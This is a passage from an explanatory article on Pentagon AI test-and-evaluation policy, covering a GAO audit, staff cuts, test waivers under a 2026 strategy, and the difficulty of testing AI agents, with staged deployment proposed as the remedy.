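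In a response, the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a little-known website's summary of the audit. Manual 5000.101 directs test organisations to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to training data and models. Without that access, testers may be unable to check whether their test images were in the training set.

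The audit also found a staff shortage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April. A council meant to help organisations solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

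GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing needs. The department agreed, though officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. KJZZ reports that the department had made neither change by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out.

The Pentagon's operational test office, which issued Manual 5000.101, has also lost staff. In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He justified the cut by saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. The office's director decides on exceptions to the manual for programmes it oversees. With fewer staff, the office might examine requests for exceptions less closely or take longer over them.

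GAO's survey ran from June to August 2025, too soon after the cut to show much of its effect and before the Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026.

### Speed and the power to waive tests

The January 2026 strategy gives priority to speed. According to GAO, it sets new timelines for AI development, calls for an "AI first" force and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. It also allows officials to waive test requirements not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

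A force that spends months testing a better system keeps using the worse one in the meantime, which is a serious argument for speed. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the new system is to be bad and how quickly the force would notice.

Suppose analysts get 10% of identifications wrong. A new system would probably lower the error rate to 8%, but it might raise it to 20%. The army can use the system immediately or test it for three months first, and the test always gives the right answer. Over a year, testing first leads to fewer errors if the chance of the bad outcome is above about 5%. If the army would monitor the system and withdraw a bad one after three months anyway, that threshold rises to about 17%.

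A force therefore has a stronger case for skipping tests to move faster if it monitors its systems well. The calculation counts all errors equally, so it is a poor guide for a weapon that could kill many civilians before anyone withdrew it.

Supporters of testing also dispute that it slows adoption overall. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. Kapusta and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of many military AI systems partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements, and expect clear requirements to help developers deliver sooner. The Pentagon said in its 2022 plan that trust in AI would speed adoption. These arguments support rules that developers can follow easily, but they don't show that every existing test is worthwhile.

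Waiving a test does little harm if the test would have added little evidence, such as another month of flights over the same dry road, but it is more dangerous if that was the only test in snow. An army can limit the risk by listing the missing evidence as a doubt in the assurance case and leaving the untested conditions out of the operating envelope.

### Systems without a fixed test set

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is a model that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps, using other software and using records of its earlier work. Such agents usually run on language models, which Manual 5000.101 does not cover because they are generative AI.

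Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. Testers normally assume that they can define what a system might do, that it stays the same after the test, that tests of its parts predict how the whole will behave, and that people can supervise it.

If an agent chose which images to send to the example recogniser, the share of snow images would depend on its choices, so testers couldn't fix that share in advance. An agent's errors can also accumulate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. Its memory also changes as it works, so the system in use next week may differ from the one testers examined, even if nobody has updated it.

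Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support broad claims about an agent, though narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers could limit the claim to a defined set of missions, judge the whole sequence of actions instead of the final answer, measure how much repeated runs differ, and check that software blocks forbidden actions. The study reviews methods and does not test an agent, so it can't establish how often agents fail. It also doesn't settle how to test whether people can supervise them.

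Because some of the evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues propose that forces introduce agents in stages, monitor them, and keep reviewing whether to approve them. Test results would expire under conditions set in advance, and named people would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.
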